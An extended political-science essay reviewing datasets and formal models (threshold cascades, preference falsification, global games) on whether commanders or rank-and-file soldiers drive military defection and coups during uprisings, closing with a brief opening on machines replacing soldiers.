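Researchers needed testimony, messages and the times of events to work out who decided in Bangladesh or Tunisia. Those who compare dozens of uprisings know much less about each one, but they can find out whether a pattern is common or limited to one army.

*Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduced the newest dataset of this kind. Three of its four authors also wrote *Disaggregating Defection*, which found that shirking, vocal support for the opposition and withdrawal of support for the regime were more likely in nonviolent campaigns, while desertion and side-switching were more likely in violent ones. Large-scale shifts of loyalty were more likely in nonviolent campaigns.

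They attribute the difference to how difficult and dangerous each kind of campaign makes it for security forces to repress, fight or leave. A soldier facing a peaceful crowd may hate the idea of shooting, but he is in little danger and has no rebel army to join, so his easiest option is to do less than he was told. In an armed conflict, he may die if he stays, and the rebels may take him in if he leaves.

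These findings probably have something to do with rank, because some forms of disloyalty matter much more when a commander chooses them. A general who declares that he no longer supports the president may keep a whole garrison in barracks, while the same declaration from a private changes very little. Desertion, by contrast, is open to almost anyone. Researchers who study peaceful protests will therefore tend to find commanders making the visible decisions, and those who study civil wars will find more soldiers leaving. This is only an inference, since the five categories describe what people did, not their rank.

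### Whose choice researchers record

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied what military leaders do in a "dictator's endgame", when a mostly peaceful movement demands that the ruler go, the police cannot contain it, and he needs the army to survive. Of the 79 campaigns against autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2014 that they considered, 40 fitted this definition.

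They then sorted the responses into three types: repression, loyalty shifts and coups. In repression, the armed forces used large-scale violence against the protesters. In a loyalty shift, the military declined to do so although the ruler wanted it to. This category includes staying in barracks, so it is broader than defection as used here. The counts below come from their list of cases.

| Response of the military | Uprisings | Ruler gone within a year | Democratic transition within three years |
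|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Rulers did worse when the military abandoned them, but most rulers whose armies attacked the protesters also fell within a year. Some of them lost power for reasons that had little to do with soldiers. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, and the party leader's colleagues then pushed him out. In Venezuela in 1958, however, discontent with President Marcos Pérez Jiménez set off mutinies and defections, and he fled after losing the loyalty of much of the military. Croissant and colleagues still count Venezuela as a case of repression because they coded the military's initial reaction.

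They also treat defection as a decision by the institution, which they distinguish from desertion by individual soldiers or officers. They therefore code Yemen, Libya and Syria in 2011 all as repression, so the dataset cannot distinguish Yemen's unit defections from Syria's individual ones. It also cannot provide evidence that leaders matter more than soldiers, because the researchers assumed from the start that the top of the hierarchy has the most influence. That assumption is reasonable for a study of how military leaders respond to protest, and is a problem only if someone cites the results as proof that leaders decide.

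Dworschak counts a defection whenever any part of the military, paramilitaries or police switches sides and openly supports the opposition. The leadership is often involved, but lower ranks or the police can be enough. His data cover 144 campaigns in 91 countries from 1981 to 2006 and record whether a defection occurred in each year of each campaign. A year is coded the same way whether a general brings over a division, a few policemen join a march, or both happen.

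Defections occurred in 22 per cent of the 592 campaign-years with data on defection. Another 336 campaign-years lacked this data, so the statistical model estimated the missing values. The results held up when those years were left out.

Dworschak's main finding is about differentiation, his term for dividing a government's forces so that each can specialise, rather than splitting them into rivals as a precaution against coups. For a country with a very low risk of a coup, his model predicts a 76 per cent chance of defection when the forces are undivided and 14 per cent when they are moderately divided. He argues that specialised forces are better at containing an uprising, so their members expect the government to survive and stay with it. Commanders might stay because they expect the ruler to win, or soldiers might stay because they have better training and equipment, and a yes-or-no measure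 of defection cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In his model, violent campaigns also have more than three times the odds of defection, which seems to agree with Dahl and colleagues' finding on side-switching. But his data summary classes only 22 per cent of campaign-years as violent. That is surprisingly low for a period in which many insurgencies lasted a decade or more, so the label might be reversed. If it is, his result would contradict theirs.

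### Coups and the rank of their leaders

Researchers have much better data on the rank of coup leaders, because a coup usually has a leader whose name and position newspapers report. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, identified the leaders of 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. They classed defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the armed services and members of ruling juntas as elite officers, and everyone else as combat officers. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and combat officers in 29 per cent. An attempt counted as a success if the plotters held power for ten days.

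The figures divide officers into political insiders and outsiders, so they compare generals with colonels only roughly. By another researcher's coding, 49 of the combat officers' coups included a general, and 40 of the elite officers' coups did not. Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt appears in both groups as a colonel. He was a political outsider when he led the 1952 coup, but he belonged to the junta by 1954, when he pushed aside General Naguib.

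In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, the political scientist Naunihal Singh divides plotters into three groups by rank: generals; the majors and colonels who command most fighting units; and junior officers, sergeants and enlisted men. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh finds that coups led by higher-ranking plotters are more likely to succeed.

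Singh's explanation is that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what most of the others will do. An officer who hears that a coup has begun doesn't know who will win. He wants to avoid being on the losing side or fighting other soldiers from his own army, so he tries to guess which side his fellow officers will join. A general can influence that guess because he has contacts across the army, and if he announces on the radio that his side has won, officers are more likely to believe him than they would a captain. If enough of them believe him, they join his side and it does win. Officers in Ghana told Singh that they chose a side by considering who would win and their responsibility to their soldiers, and that their political views had little to do with it.

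Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, points out that generals may succeed more often because they control more troops and weapons. This is a fair objection, but majors and colonels are closer to the soldiers and usually command the units that would fight. If only firepower mattered, they would succeed more often than they do. The success rates therefore give some support to the idea that senior officers win by persuading other officers that they have already won.

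A failed coup in Japan shows how this can work against junior officers even when they already have soldiers with them. In February 1936, lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand men into central Tokyo, killed several political and military leaders, and occupied large parts of the area. Orbach describes these officers as becoming almost paralysed whenever they met senior officers. After the emperor ordered the army to suppress the rising, their senior allies withdrew and their soldiers began to desert. A high share of the soldiers had followed them on the first morning, but that share collapsed once the men could see that the rest of the army was against them.

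But support from senior officers is not always enough. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though all the high-level officers supported it. Boris Yeltsin's side had spread the story that officers and soldiers were leaving the plotters in great numbers. In Orbach's summary of Singh's account, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they called off the attack on parliament at the last moment. A table of coups lists this only as a failure by senior officers and leaves out the disobedience they expected from their troops.

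The gap in success rates may also exaggerate the advantage of rank. Elite officers often know more about the army and the government than captains do, so they can wait until they are likely to win. The 29 per cent figure may partly reflect bad timing or desperation. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that starting in 1950 leaves out the many coups in Europe, China and Japan between the wars.

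Commanders' power to coordinate a coup may not carry over to an uprising, even if it is as great as these figures suggest. A coup usually needs only a few units to act while the rest of the army stays out of the way, so soldiers who do nothing help whichever side is ahead. Clearing a city of protesters requires thousands of soldiers to do unpleasant work, possibly for weeks, and those who do nothing make it harder. Commanders therefore need much less cooperation from the rank and file for a coup than for repression.

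### Coups during uprisings

Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, studied coups during mass uprisings. They identified 77 uprisings in non-democratic countries between 1945 and 2014. Each had to involve more than 50,000 people or 3 per cent of the population, include more than one social group, target the ruler, and last at least a week unless the ruler resigned or crushed it sooner. The military attempted a coup in 22 of them and succeeded every time.

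Elite officers led 18 of the 22 coups, or 82 per cent, compared with about 42 per cent of coups in general. Koehler and Albrecht give two reasons. First, the rulers in these cases had been in office for an average of ten and a half years, twice as long as the targets of ordinary coups, and had had time to make plotting difficult. Senior officers were better placed to overcome this, partly because they meet daily during a crisis. Second, senior officers had more to lose from a revolution and could hope to save the rest of the regime by removing the ruler themselves.

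The other four coups also all succeeded. If each had only the usual 29 per cent chance, the probability of all four succeeding would be under 1 per cent. An uprising may make it obvious that the ruler will fall, in which case other officers don't need a general to tell them. But four cases are very few, and a failed attempt by junior officers during an uprising could easily be recorded as a mutiny or not at all.

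One of the four took place in Burkina Faso in 2014, when Isaac Zida, the deputy commander of the presidential guard, sidelined the army's leadership and took power. In 2011, young soldiers with no known organisation had mutinied across the country, communicating by word of mouth and mobile phone. The most serious revolt was in the presidential guard. Koehler and Albrecht see those mutinies as a test run. An officer who had watched the guard revolt then would have had a better idea of what its members might do in 2014.

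Some of the generals who led coups may also have done so because they expected their soldiers to refuse orders, since Koehler and Albrecht argue that the threat of insubordination limits what military leaders can do. Their figure of 82 per cent shows who carried out the coups, but not how many of those officers acted out of fear of their own men.

### United and fractured defections

In a study of military responses to protest, the political scientist Kingma Neu (2018) distinguishes defections by whether the military stays united. In a united defection, the leadership shifts its loyalty on behalf of the whole organisation. In a fractured one, part of the military turns against the ruler and part stays loyal.

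She argues that a united military can both help and hurt protesters, because it remains strong enough to control the transition. In Mali in 1991, officers under Lieutenant Colonel Amadou Toumani Touré arrested President Moussa Traoré and set up a council of 17 officers to run the transition. Civilians had no say until the opposition forced the officers to include them. In Bangladesh in 1990, junior officers turned against President Hussain Muhammad Ershad while senior officers stayed loyal. The military was then too divided to control the transition, and the new civilian government was able to put it under oversight.

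A fractured defection can start with commanders, as Yemen's did in 2011. Kingma Neu's two types are therefore a poor guide to who defected first. They describe how much of a military defected together, which helps predict what it can do afterwards.

Similarly, Albrecht and colleagues find that a coup by combat officers roughly doubles the likelihood of a democratic transition, while one by elite officers has no statistically significant effect. But the two estimates are 0.80 and 0.50 on the model's scale, with standard errors of 0.33 and 0.37, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

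In later research on campaigns from 1950 to 2011, Kingma Neu (2021) asked why some disloyal militaries seize power and others only defect. A ruler who puts loyalists in command and favours rival forces gives the military reasons to turn on him but also makes a coup harder to organise, so officers are more likely to defect instead. Her example is Benin in 1990. She finds a coup more likely when a ruler who came to power with the army's help replaces his military supporters with a civilian party, which angers officers without weakening them as much. If she is right, commanders' ability to coordinate depends partly on what the ruler has done to them.

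Her example of a coup is Mali in 1991, which she had used three years earlier as an example of a united defection. Koehler and Albrecht also call it a coup, whereas Croissant and colleagues call it repression. These labels can be compatible, since an army may shoot at protesters first and remove the president later. The two teams' datasets also differ on Venezuela in 1958 and Myanmar in 1988, which are repression in one and coups in the other, and on Romania in 1989, which is a loyalty shift in one and a coup in the other.

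With so few cases, differences in coding affect the results. If Croissant and colleagues had coded Mali and Venezuela as coups, four of the eight coups in their data would have led to a democratic transition within three years, instead of two of six.

The accounts of Bangladesh are harder to reconcile. Croissant and colleagues code the military leadership's choice in 1990 as a loyalty shift, while Kingma Neu writes that the senior officers remained loyal. They may have different officers or different days in mind, but these specialists disagree about whether the senior officers or their juniors abandoned Ershad, which is central to the question of rank.

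### Mutinies as evidence from below

Schiel and colleagues' count of African mutinies is some of the best cross-national evidence of soldiers acting together against authority. Mutinies became more frequent after the Cold War, but they rarely turned into coups. Mali was an exception in 2012, when a small local mutiny escalated until Captain Amadou Sanogo and his supporters left their barracks for the capital and removed the government. Countries that had a mutiny were also more likely to have a coup later.

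These cases show that soldiers can often overcome the fear of informers and act as a group. They are weaker evidence about uprisings because, by definition, the soldiers did not mainly aim to change who governs. A government can end a mutiny over pay by paying the soldiers, who can then go back to work. Soldiers who join an uprising have no such compromise if the ruler survives, so they need more confidence in each other and in the outcome.

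Mutinies are hard to count, even though they are collective and often noisy. Schiel and colleagues found 35 mutinies that an earlier study of West and Central Africa had not included for the same countries and years. They count four in Côte d'Ivoire in 2017. Another researcher, using ACLED's data and a much broader definition, reported more than forty, partly because those data list a mutiny separately for each town it reaches. The ratio of mutinies to coups or defections therefore depends heavily on the source.

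### What goes unrecorded

Researchers can miss dozens of mutinies, and Schiel and colleagues acknowledge that reporting biases probably kept some out of their own data. Researchers are likely to miss far more soldiers who desert alone, for example by not returning from leave. A conscript who deserts usually wants nobody to notice, whereas a general who changes sides announces it, and both his new allies and his enemies have reasons to repeat the news.

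Any dataset that relies on news reports almost certainly overstates the share of defections led by commanders. In a hypothetical set of 40 uprisings, suppose that commanders led the defection in 10 and soldiers led it in the other 30. If researchers detect 9 of the first group but only 6 of the second, they will conclude that commanders led 60 per cent of the defections, although the true share is 25 per cent.

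Datasets can also leave out whole uprisings. Croissant and colleagues drew on NAVCO 2.0, a list of large campaigns against governments, as did Dworschak. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) used a dataset with nearly three times as many nonviolent episodes. Many of the additional episodes are little known, and many failed. If the security forces in them mostly obeyed, NAVCO 2.0 exaggerates how often armies defect.

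Chin and colleagues also argue that people are less likely to rise up against a ruler whose security forces are personally loyal to him, because they expect those forces to shoot. Nearly 60 per cent of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent campaign. Some of the most obedient armies may be missing from the data because they have never faced one.

Croissant and colleagues excluded campaigns that met with less than medium-scale repression because they assumed that a ruler turns to the army only after the police have tried force and failed. That rule may remove some of the cases in which soldiers had the most influence, where a ruler gave way early because he doubted that anyone would shoot for him.

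It is also hard to tell how much defections contribute to a campaign's success. Dahl (2016) reported in *Military Defection* that campaigns are much more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces side with the protesters. But Kingma Neu found that defections are more likely when campaigns are large, and large campaigns may succeed for other reasons, such as strikes or splits in the ruling party.

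Defections can appear to help campaigns succeed even when they have no effect, if they are more common in large campaigns and large campaigns succeed more often. In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, 70 per cent of the 50 large ones succeed and 20 per cent of the 50 small ones do. Defections occur in 30 of the large campaigns and 5 of the small ones. Even if those defections had no effect, campaigns with defections would succeed 63 per cent of the time and those without 35 per cent. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing campaigns of similar size, but they would also need to know when the defections happened. Officers and soldiers often join the side they think is winning, and in yearly data a colonel who defects the day after the president flees cannot be distinguished from one who defected a month before.

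### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim is that officers close to the top are much better than others at organising a coup. It rests on hundreds of attempts, and Singh found the same tendency using rank instead of political position. It is also reasonably clear that senior officers usually lead when the military seizes power during a mass uprising. This second finding could be biased if researchers missed failed attempts by junior officers, but they would be unlikely to miss many successful ones.

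The evidence that commanders decide whether an army defects is much weaker. Croissant and colleagues show that rulers tend to fall when military leaders abandon them, but those leaders may have been responding to their soldiers, to the size of the crowd, or to signs that the ruler would fall anyway. The evidence that the rank and file decide is no stronger. Dworschak's data include defections by lower ranks but don't separate them from defections by generals, and the African mutinies were mostly about issues other than an uprising.

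These studies also don't show what share of a commander's troops typically follow him when he defects, because they record whether a loyalty shift or defection happened, but not how many people a commander led or how many went with him. To test claims about rank directly, researchers would need to know the orders given at each level and who left each unit, with whom and on what date. They could then check whether departures clustered by unit. For most uprisings since 1945, nobody has collected this information, and much of it may exist only in army files or in the memories of people who have good reasons to distort the truth.

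## Individual tipping points and commander-led models compared

A list of everyone who left an army, with units and dates, would help researchers only if they knew what pattern to look for. Mathematical models can show how the list would differ depending on whether soldiers decided for themselves or commanders decided for their units. Scholars developed most of these models to study rioters, revolutionaries or currency speculators, who don't take orders from one another. The examples below use imaginary armies and numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

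### A threshold for every soldier

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, asked how many people in a crowd will join a riot. Joining becomes safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. He defined a person's threshold as the share of the group they must see join before joining too. An instigator, who would riot alone, has a threshold of zero.

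Defection can work in the same way. Suppose each of 100 soldiers will defect once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The soldier with a threshold of 0 defects first. The soldier with a threshold of 1 has now seen one defection, so he follows, then the soldier with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have defected.

If a soldier whose threshold is 2 replaces the one whose threshold is 1, the instigator still defects, but nobody is willing to be second, and the other 99 stay. Although the two groups are almost identical, the number of defectors falls from 100 to one.

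The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of soldiers whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r* be the share who have defected so far. At the next step the share becomes *F*(*r*), and the cascade stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. Granovetter applied this to hypothetical crowds of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 and changed the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary. When the thresholds were fairly close together, about six people rioted. Once the standard deviation passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100.

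This makes it risky to infer what soldiers wanted from how many left. An army that loses six men in a hundred may be full of contented soldiers, or it may have come close to losing nearly everyone. Real armies are probably less delicately balanced than these examples. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds. For instance, a soldier who goes home because his mother is ill might add the one departure needed to keep the cascade going.

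### Soldiers who hide what they want

A soldier may be able to see how many others have left, but not how many would like to. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution on the difference between what people want in private and what they say in public. In his model, supporters of a side reward anyone who declares for it, and the reward grows with their number. A person also feels psychological discomfort if his declaration contradicts his own beliefs. Someone who hates the government will therefore switch to the opposition even when he expects it to be fairly small, whereas someone who mildly dislikes the government will wait until he expects the opposition to be large.

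Because people hide their views, a government can be close to collapse without anyone knowing. In two of Kuran's examples, everyone outside the opposition's leadership publicly supports the government at the start, so an observer who counted public supporters would see no difference between them. In one, people abandon the government in large numbers only if they expect the opposition's share of support to pass 50 per cent. In the other, 20 per cent is enough, because the opposition has become better at rewarding those who join it.

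Fear of informers kept many Syrian soldiers from finding out whether others shared their doubts, whereas officers in Bangladesh could hear at the army chief's meeting that others did.

Kuran also gives some people more weight than others. A lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, and a soldier counts for more than a civilian, so a small but influential part of the population can carry out a revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, feared that the Shah would use his 700,000-man army against it. According to Kuran, Khomeini told his followers not to attack the soldiers, and he spread the message that the soldiers sympathized with the crowds.

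In Kuran's model, a lieutenant who changes sides adds more to the opposition's total than a peasant would, but he does not bring his platoon with him. Kuran also assumes that even the most influential ordinary participants have so little effect on the outcome that they ignore it and consider only what they will personally gain or lose. This assumption is reasonable for a lieutenant, but a general who commands a division knows that his choice may bring down the government.

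Kuran writes that the regiments in Petrograd fell apart when they met the crowds in February 1917, partly because they had many new recruits. But the Volhynia company mutinied together in its own barracks, without its officers, and the revolt then spread so fast partly because whole companies joined at once.

### Putting the soldiers into companies

The same 100 soldiers, with thresholds from 0 to 99, can be divided into ten companies of ten. Assuming for now that soldiers always obey, each company stays or changes sides with its commander. Each commander has his own threshold, which is the number of companies that must change sides before he does.

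If every commander needs at least one other company to defect first, nobody defects. The soldiers want the same things they wanted when all 100 of them defected, but the one who would have defected alone and the one who would have followed him now do as their commanders tell them.

Now suppose the commanders' thresholds run from 0 to 9. One commander defects first with his company, a second who needed to see one company defect follows with his, and so on until all ten companies have defected. This would happen even if every soldier were too loyal or too frightened to defect alone.

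Real soldiers do not always obey, so the following share may be lower than 100 per cent. If commanders count how many colleagues have declared against the ruler, all ten still defect at a following share of 80 per cent, and they bring 80 soldiers. But commanders may care more about how many armed men are on the other side. Suppose the boldest commander needs none, the next needs 5, the next 10, and so on up to 45. With a following share of 50 per cent, each company adds five soldiers, just enough to persuade one more commander. At 40 per cent, the boldest commander brings only four men, and no other commander defects.

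| Soldiers' own thresholds | Commanders' thresholds | Following share | Soldiers who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 soldiers | No commanders | – | 100 |
| 0 to 99 soldiers | At least 1 company each | 100% | 0 |
| Nobody would go alone | 0 to 9 companies | 100% | 100 |
| Nobody would go alone | 0 to 9 companies | 80% | 80 |
| Nobody would go alone | 0, 5, 10 … 45 soldiers | 50% | 50 |
| Nobody would go alone | 0, 5, 10 … 45 soldiers | 40% | 4 |

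A modest drop in obedience can therefore have a much larger effect on the army. The example understates this effect, because a real commander who saw a colleague arrive with four men out of ten would also wonder how many of his own would come.

A commander can also set off a cascade among soldiers he does not command. In the earlier group of 100, one man leaves and 99 stay because nobody has a threshold of 1. If a commander defects with his company of ten, at least ten soldiers have gone, which is enough for men in other companies with thresholds of 10 or lower to follow. If their own commanders cannot stop them, all 100 eventually go. About ninety of them leave without orders, so a researcher who counted departures would conclude that the rank and file had decided, even though nearly all the soldiers would have stayed if that one commander had.

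Some models leave out the soldiers. *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) describes the collapse of states as a cascade among factions, each of which may be a person or a group whose members want similar enough things to act together. Treating a division as one faction is convenient, but it means assuming that all its soldiers follow their commander.

### Expectations instead of head counts

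The deadlock among commanders who each wait for another arises partly because the model assumes that people respond only to what others have already done. A real commander who knows that nine colleagues are each waiting for someone to go first can go first himself and expect them to join him within hours. Two commanders who trust each other can also agree to move together. Real commanders hesitate because they don't know how the others will respond.

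Economists study this kind of uncertainty with global games. Each player chooses whether to attack a regime, and the attack succeeds only if enough people join. Nobody knows exactly how strong the regime is, but each player receives a private signal, a slightly different piece of information about its strength. A soldier whose signal suggests that the regime is weak has two reasons to attack. The regime is probably easier to bring down, and other soldiers have probably received similar signals, so they are more likely to join. In equilibrium, each player attacks if his signal of the regime's strength is below a cutoff.

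Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, applied such a model to coups. Their players all have the same influence, and there are too many for any one to affect the result. The paper calls the players citizens but notes that they could equally be officers. Each gains *b* by joining a successful attempt and loses *k* by joining a failed one. When the signals are very accurate, the regime falls if the share of players needed to overthrow it is at most *b*/(*b* + *k*).

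Suppose a player gains 2 from success and loses 3 from failure, so the formula gives 40 per cent. A player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so he puts the chance of success at 60 per cent, since 0.6 × 2 equals 0.4 × 3. To be 60 per cent sure that the regime is weaker than its breaking point, he must have a signal slightly below that point. If the regime is at its breaking point, only 40 per cent of players will have signals that low, so 40 per cent will attack. At the breaking point, just enough players attack to succeed, so the regime must be one that 40 per cent of players can bring down.

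A regime that would fall if half the players attacked therefore survives, although every player would gain if they all attacked. Each holds back because they are too unsure that the others will attack.

When people receive very accurate signals of a regime's strength, they all attack if it is weaker than the breaking point, and none attack if it is stronger. An army whose soldiers all decided for themselves might therefore abandon a ruler almost at once, without a general leading them, so a rapid collapse is poor evidence that commanders caused it.

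Baker and colleagues fitted their model to coups from 1950 to 2021. They had no counts of participants, so they treated coups labelled "conspiratorial" in their data as small and those labelled "popular" as large. All 198 small coups failed, while 71 of the 82 large ones succeeded. The 198 failures look suspicious, because small groups of plotters have sometimes seized power. If the "conspiratorial" label mainly marks plots that the authorities uncovered before the coup began, these coups failed by definition and are no evidence that numbers matter.

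The model also leaves out rank. If a coup succeeded because officers believed a general's broadcast, the model could represent it only as a coup against a weak regime. Baker and colleagues cite one laboratory study of global games that found only limited support for the theory's predictions, and another in which simpler models of reasoning often explained people's choices better.

### What one large player changes

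In *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) added one large player to a game of this kind. They studied attacks on a fixed exchange rate by many small traders and one big speculator, such as the financier George Soros. Like a ruler, a fixed exchange rate may survive unless enough people attack it at once.

In this example, soldiers take the place of the traders. They gain 2 from success and lose 3 from failure, and a general controls 30 per cent of the army. Everyone is well informed, but the general knows either much more or much less than the soldiers. For each of these two extremes, the table gives the strongest regime that would fall, measured by the share of the army that would have to change sides. The figures are calculated from the formulas of Corsetti and colleagues.

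| What the general does | He knows much more than the soldiers | He knows much less |
|---|---|---|
| There is no general | 40% | 40% |
| He chooses at the same time as the soldiers | 58% | 40% |
| He visibly changes sides before they choose | 100% | 58% |
| He visibly stays loyal before they choose | 0% | 28% |

A well-informed general who chooses at the same time as the soldiers makes them more willing to defect, because they know that a large part of the army will probably defect if the ruler is weak. If the general knows much less than the soldiers do, they cannot rely on him to defect when the ruler is weak, and in this example his presence makes no difference.

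A general has far more influence if he moves first and everyone can see it. If he is much better informed than the soldiers, they will "follow him blindly", as Corsetti and colleagues put it. A general with 5 per cent of the army then has the same effect as one with 50 per cent, because the soldiers are responding to what he seems to know. This is close to Singh's explanation of why generals succeed in coups. If the general is badly informed, the soldiers learn only how many troops his choice has added to one side.

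Unlike a speculator's money, a general's soldiers can disobey him. If the general in the example leads 30 per cent of the army but only half of his men would follow him, he effectively controls 15 per cent, and the 58 per cent in the table falls to 49. An officer with no unit could still sway soldiers who trusted his judgement, but General Yánez's video in 2019 did not persuade Venezuela's armed forces to defect. Soldiers may have doubted that an air force planner knew more than they did about President Maduro's chances.

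The small traders in the model also lose nothing by waiting to see what the large trader does, but a soldier facing a crowd may have to shoot or refuse before his general has announced anything.

Corsetti and colleagues assume that the large player profits if the attack succeeds. They point out that a large player with a stake in the existing arrangement would make an attack less likely. Most commanders have such a stake when an uprising begins, and Bahrain's commanders kept theirs.

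Commanders can also influence soldiers by controlling what they know. In *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence*, Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn (2026) studied a game in which two generals divide their troops between two battlefields. The attacking troops refuse to fight if they think their chance of capture is above a fixed limit, and both generals plan for this. Mott and colleagues call this defection, although the troops do not join the enemy.

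In one of their examples, each general has two soldiers. The attacker sends one to each battlefield, and the defender sends both to the left. An attacking soldier who knows only how likely the generals were to choose each plan puts his chance of capture at 56 per cent. If he knows the actual deployment but not his own posting, he puts it at 50 per cent. If he also knows his posting, he puts it at 100 per cent on the left and zero on the right. Suppose soldiers refuse to attack when they put their chance of capture above 52 per cent. Both would refuse in the first case and both would attack in the second. In the third, the soldier on the left would refuse and the one on the right would attack.

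Mott and colleagues find that a general can work out how much he wants his troops to know by comparing their limit with the ratio of defenders to attackers. But all the soldiers in the game have the same limit, and those with the same estimate of the danger make the same choice, so they cannot set off a cascade by leaving one after another.

### Looking for clusters

Models of individual and commander-led defection differ most clearly in how they predict losses will be distributed across units. Suppose an army has ten battalions of 500 soldiers. If each soldier has a 30 per cent chance of leaving, whatever the others do, each battalion loses about 150 men. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 10 men, which is 2 per cent of a battalion, so nearly all the battalions will lose between 26 and 34 per cent of their soldiers. If commanders decide and soldiers obey fully, the army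 can lose the same 1,500 men because three battalions defect in full and the other seven lose nobody.

Real losses would probably fall between the two. Three battalions might lose 80 per cent of their men and the other seven just under 9 per cent, which also adds up to 1,500. The intraclass correlation measures this clustering. It is about 0 when soldiers in the same battalion leave independently and 1 when whole battalions go or stay together, and in this example it would be about 0.5. The test can also detect much weaker clustering. If the battalions' losses had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 2, the correlation would be only about 0.05, but independent decisions would almost never produce so much variation.

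Soldiers in the same unit may act alike because they influence each other, rather than because of their commander. Granovetter imagined a city in which every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent was equally common, and in which crowds of 100 people gathered at random. About 37 per cent of the crowds would contain no instigator, and another 14 per cent would contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, while others could produce dozens, even though none had a leader. Companies from the same army could likewise differ because of the chance mix of thresholds among their soldiers.

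Friendship could strengthen this effect. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man will riot once half of a crowd of 100 has joined in. Only 48 people have, but they include 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd. If friends influence him twice as much as strangers, he reacts as though 63 people out of 120 had joined, or 52.5 per cent, so he joins. Soldiers probably have most of their army friends in their own unit, so departures could spread quickly within a company but not beyond it.

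Soldiers in the same unit also share the same circumstances. Granovetter cites the sociologist Max Weber's observation that people who open their umbrellas when it starts to rain are reacting to the rain, not to each other. A battalion might likewise lose most of its men because their pay had stopped, or because the front line had moved close to their base. Even Mohsen's soldiers in Yemen had more in common than serving under the same general, since they were all stationed close to the massacre.

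To separate these explanations, researchers have to check who acted first and when. If nobody left before the commander's announcement and most of the battalion followed within hours, he probably led the defection. If a third had already left, he may have been joining his own men. Defection that spreads among friends should start with a few soldiers and take longer. If missed pay is the cause, soldiers should also leave neighbouring battalions whose commanders stay loyal. The best comparison is therefore between units with the same posting, pay and kind of recruits but different commanders.

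The level of the army at which departures cluster can also help show who made the decision. If a battalion commander decides, most of his companies should leave. If one company leaves and the next stays, the initiative more likely came from a captain, a sergeant or the men themselves. The Volhynia mutiny would have fit this second pattern in its first hours, but a list of names and dates would not have shown that a sergeant led it and the captain opposed it.

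The order in which people leave can be misleading too. Granovetter suggests estimating a person's threshold from the number of people who acted before him. He describes a test in which David Dozier used the dates when women in 18 Korean villages began using family planning to predict what happened in five other villages. The threshold method did much better than standard ones when the women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in their thresholds, although Dozier could not have known some of those characteristics in advance. The same method would fail badly for a company that marched across under orders, because the 350th soldier to cross would seem to have a threshold of 349 when he had only done what he was told.

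An even spread of departures across battalions does not prove that commanders were unimportant either. They may all have been equally strict, which would have reduced desertion by a similar amount in every battalion. A chief of staff who quietly told every unit to stop chasing deserters could also have raised desertion evenly.

### Where each model fits

A commander-led model fits best when soldiers still depend on their officers for pay and information, guards can still stop anyone who tries to leave, and the commander asks for something easy, such as guarding a crowd.

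Thresholds describe the commanders themselves well. Commanders of different units do not take orders from one another, they watch each other closely, and each can defect more safely the more of the others already have. A division matters more than a company, so a simple head count would not work, but Kuran's weights could account for the difference. The harder problem is that an army has few senior commanders, so one man's friendships or grievances can change the result. Those who defect early also know that others are watching them. The model of Corsetti and colleagues therefore suits the first general to defect openly, while thresholds suit the colonels who wait to see what happens to him.

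Among soldiers, thresholds matter most once the army can no longer watch and punish them. Granovetter notes that his model is of little interest if nearly everyone has a threshold of 0 or 100 per cent, because then few people's choices depend on what others do. Closely watched soldiers mostly have thresholds near 100 per cent, because the security service can still shoot a man who leaves after fifty others have gone. As control weakens, each departure can leave fewer guards and informers behind, which makes the next one easier. Iraq's army in March 1991 and Syria's in December 2024 were probably in this condition.

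Soldiers who leave one at a time may be acting independently. In Syria in 2011–12, a soldier might desert when he finally got home leave, and the number who had deserted before him may have mattered little. Independent desertions like his would occur at a fairly steady rate, whereas a cascade speeds up as more soldiers leave.

Soldiers have defected from Myanmar's army in small numbers without setting off a cascade. In 2021 an opposition figure predicted that a small further loss would make the army collapse, which was in effect a claim about soldiers' thresholds. Recorded defections have since fallen, although poorer reporting may explain part of the drop. If each defection made the next much more likely, the numbers should have risen.

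## What changes when machines replace ordinary soldiers

A ruler who sends machines against a crowd doesn't have to worry about desertion. How much safer this makes him depends on whether ordinary soldiers were the people he had to fear, and on who can give the machines orders.

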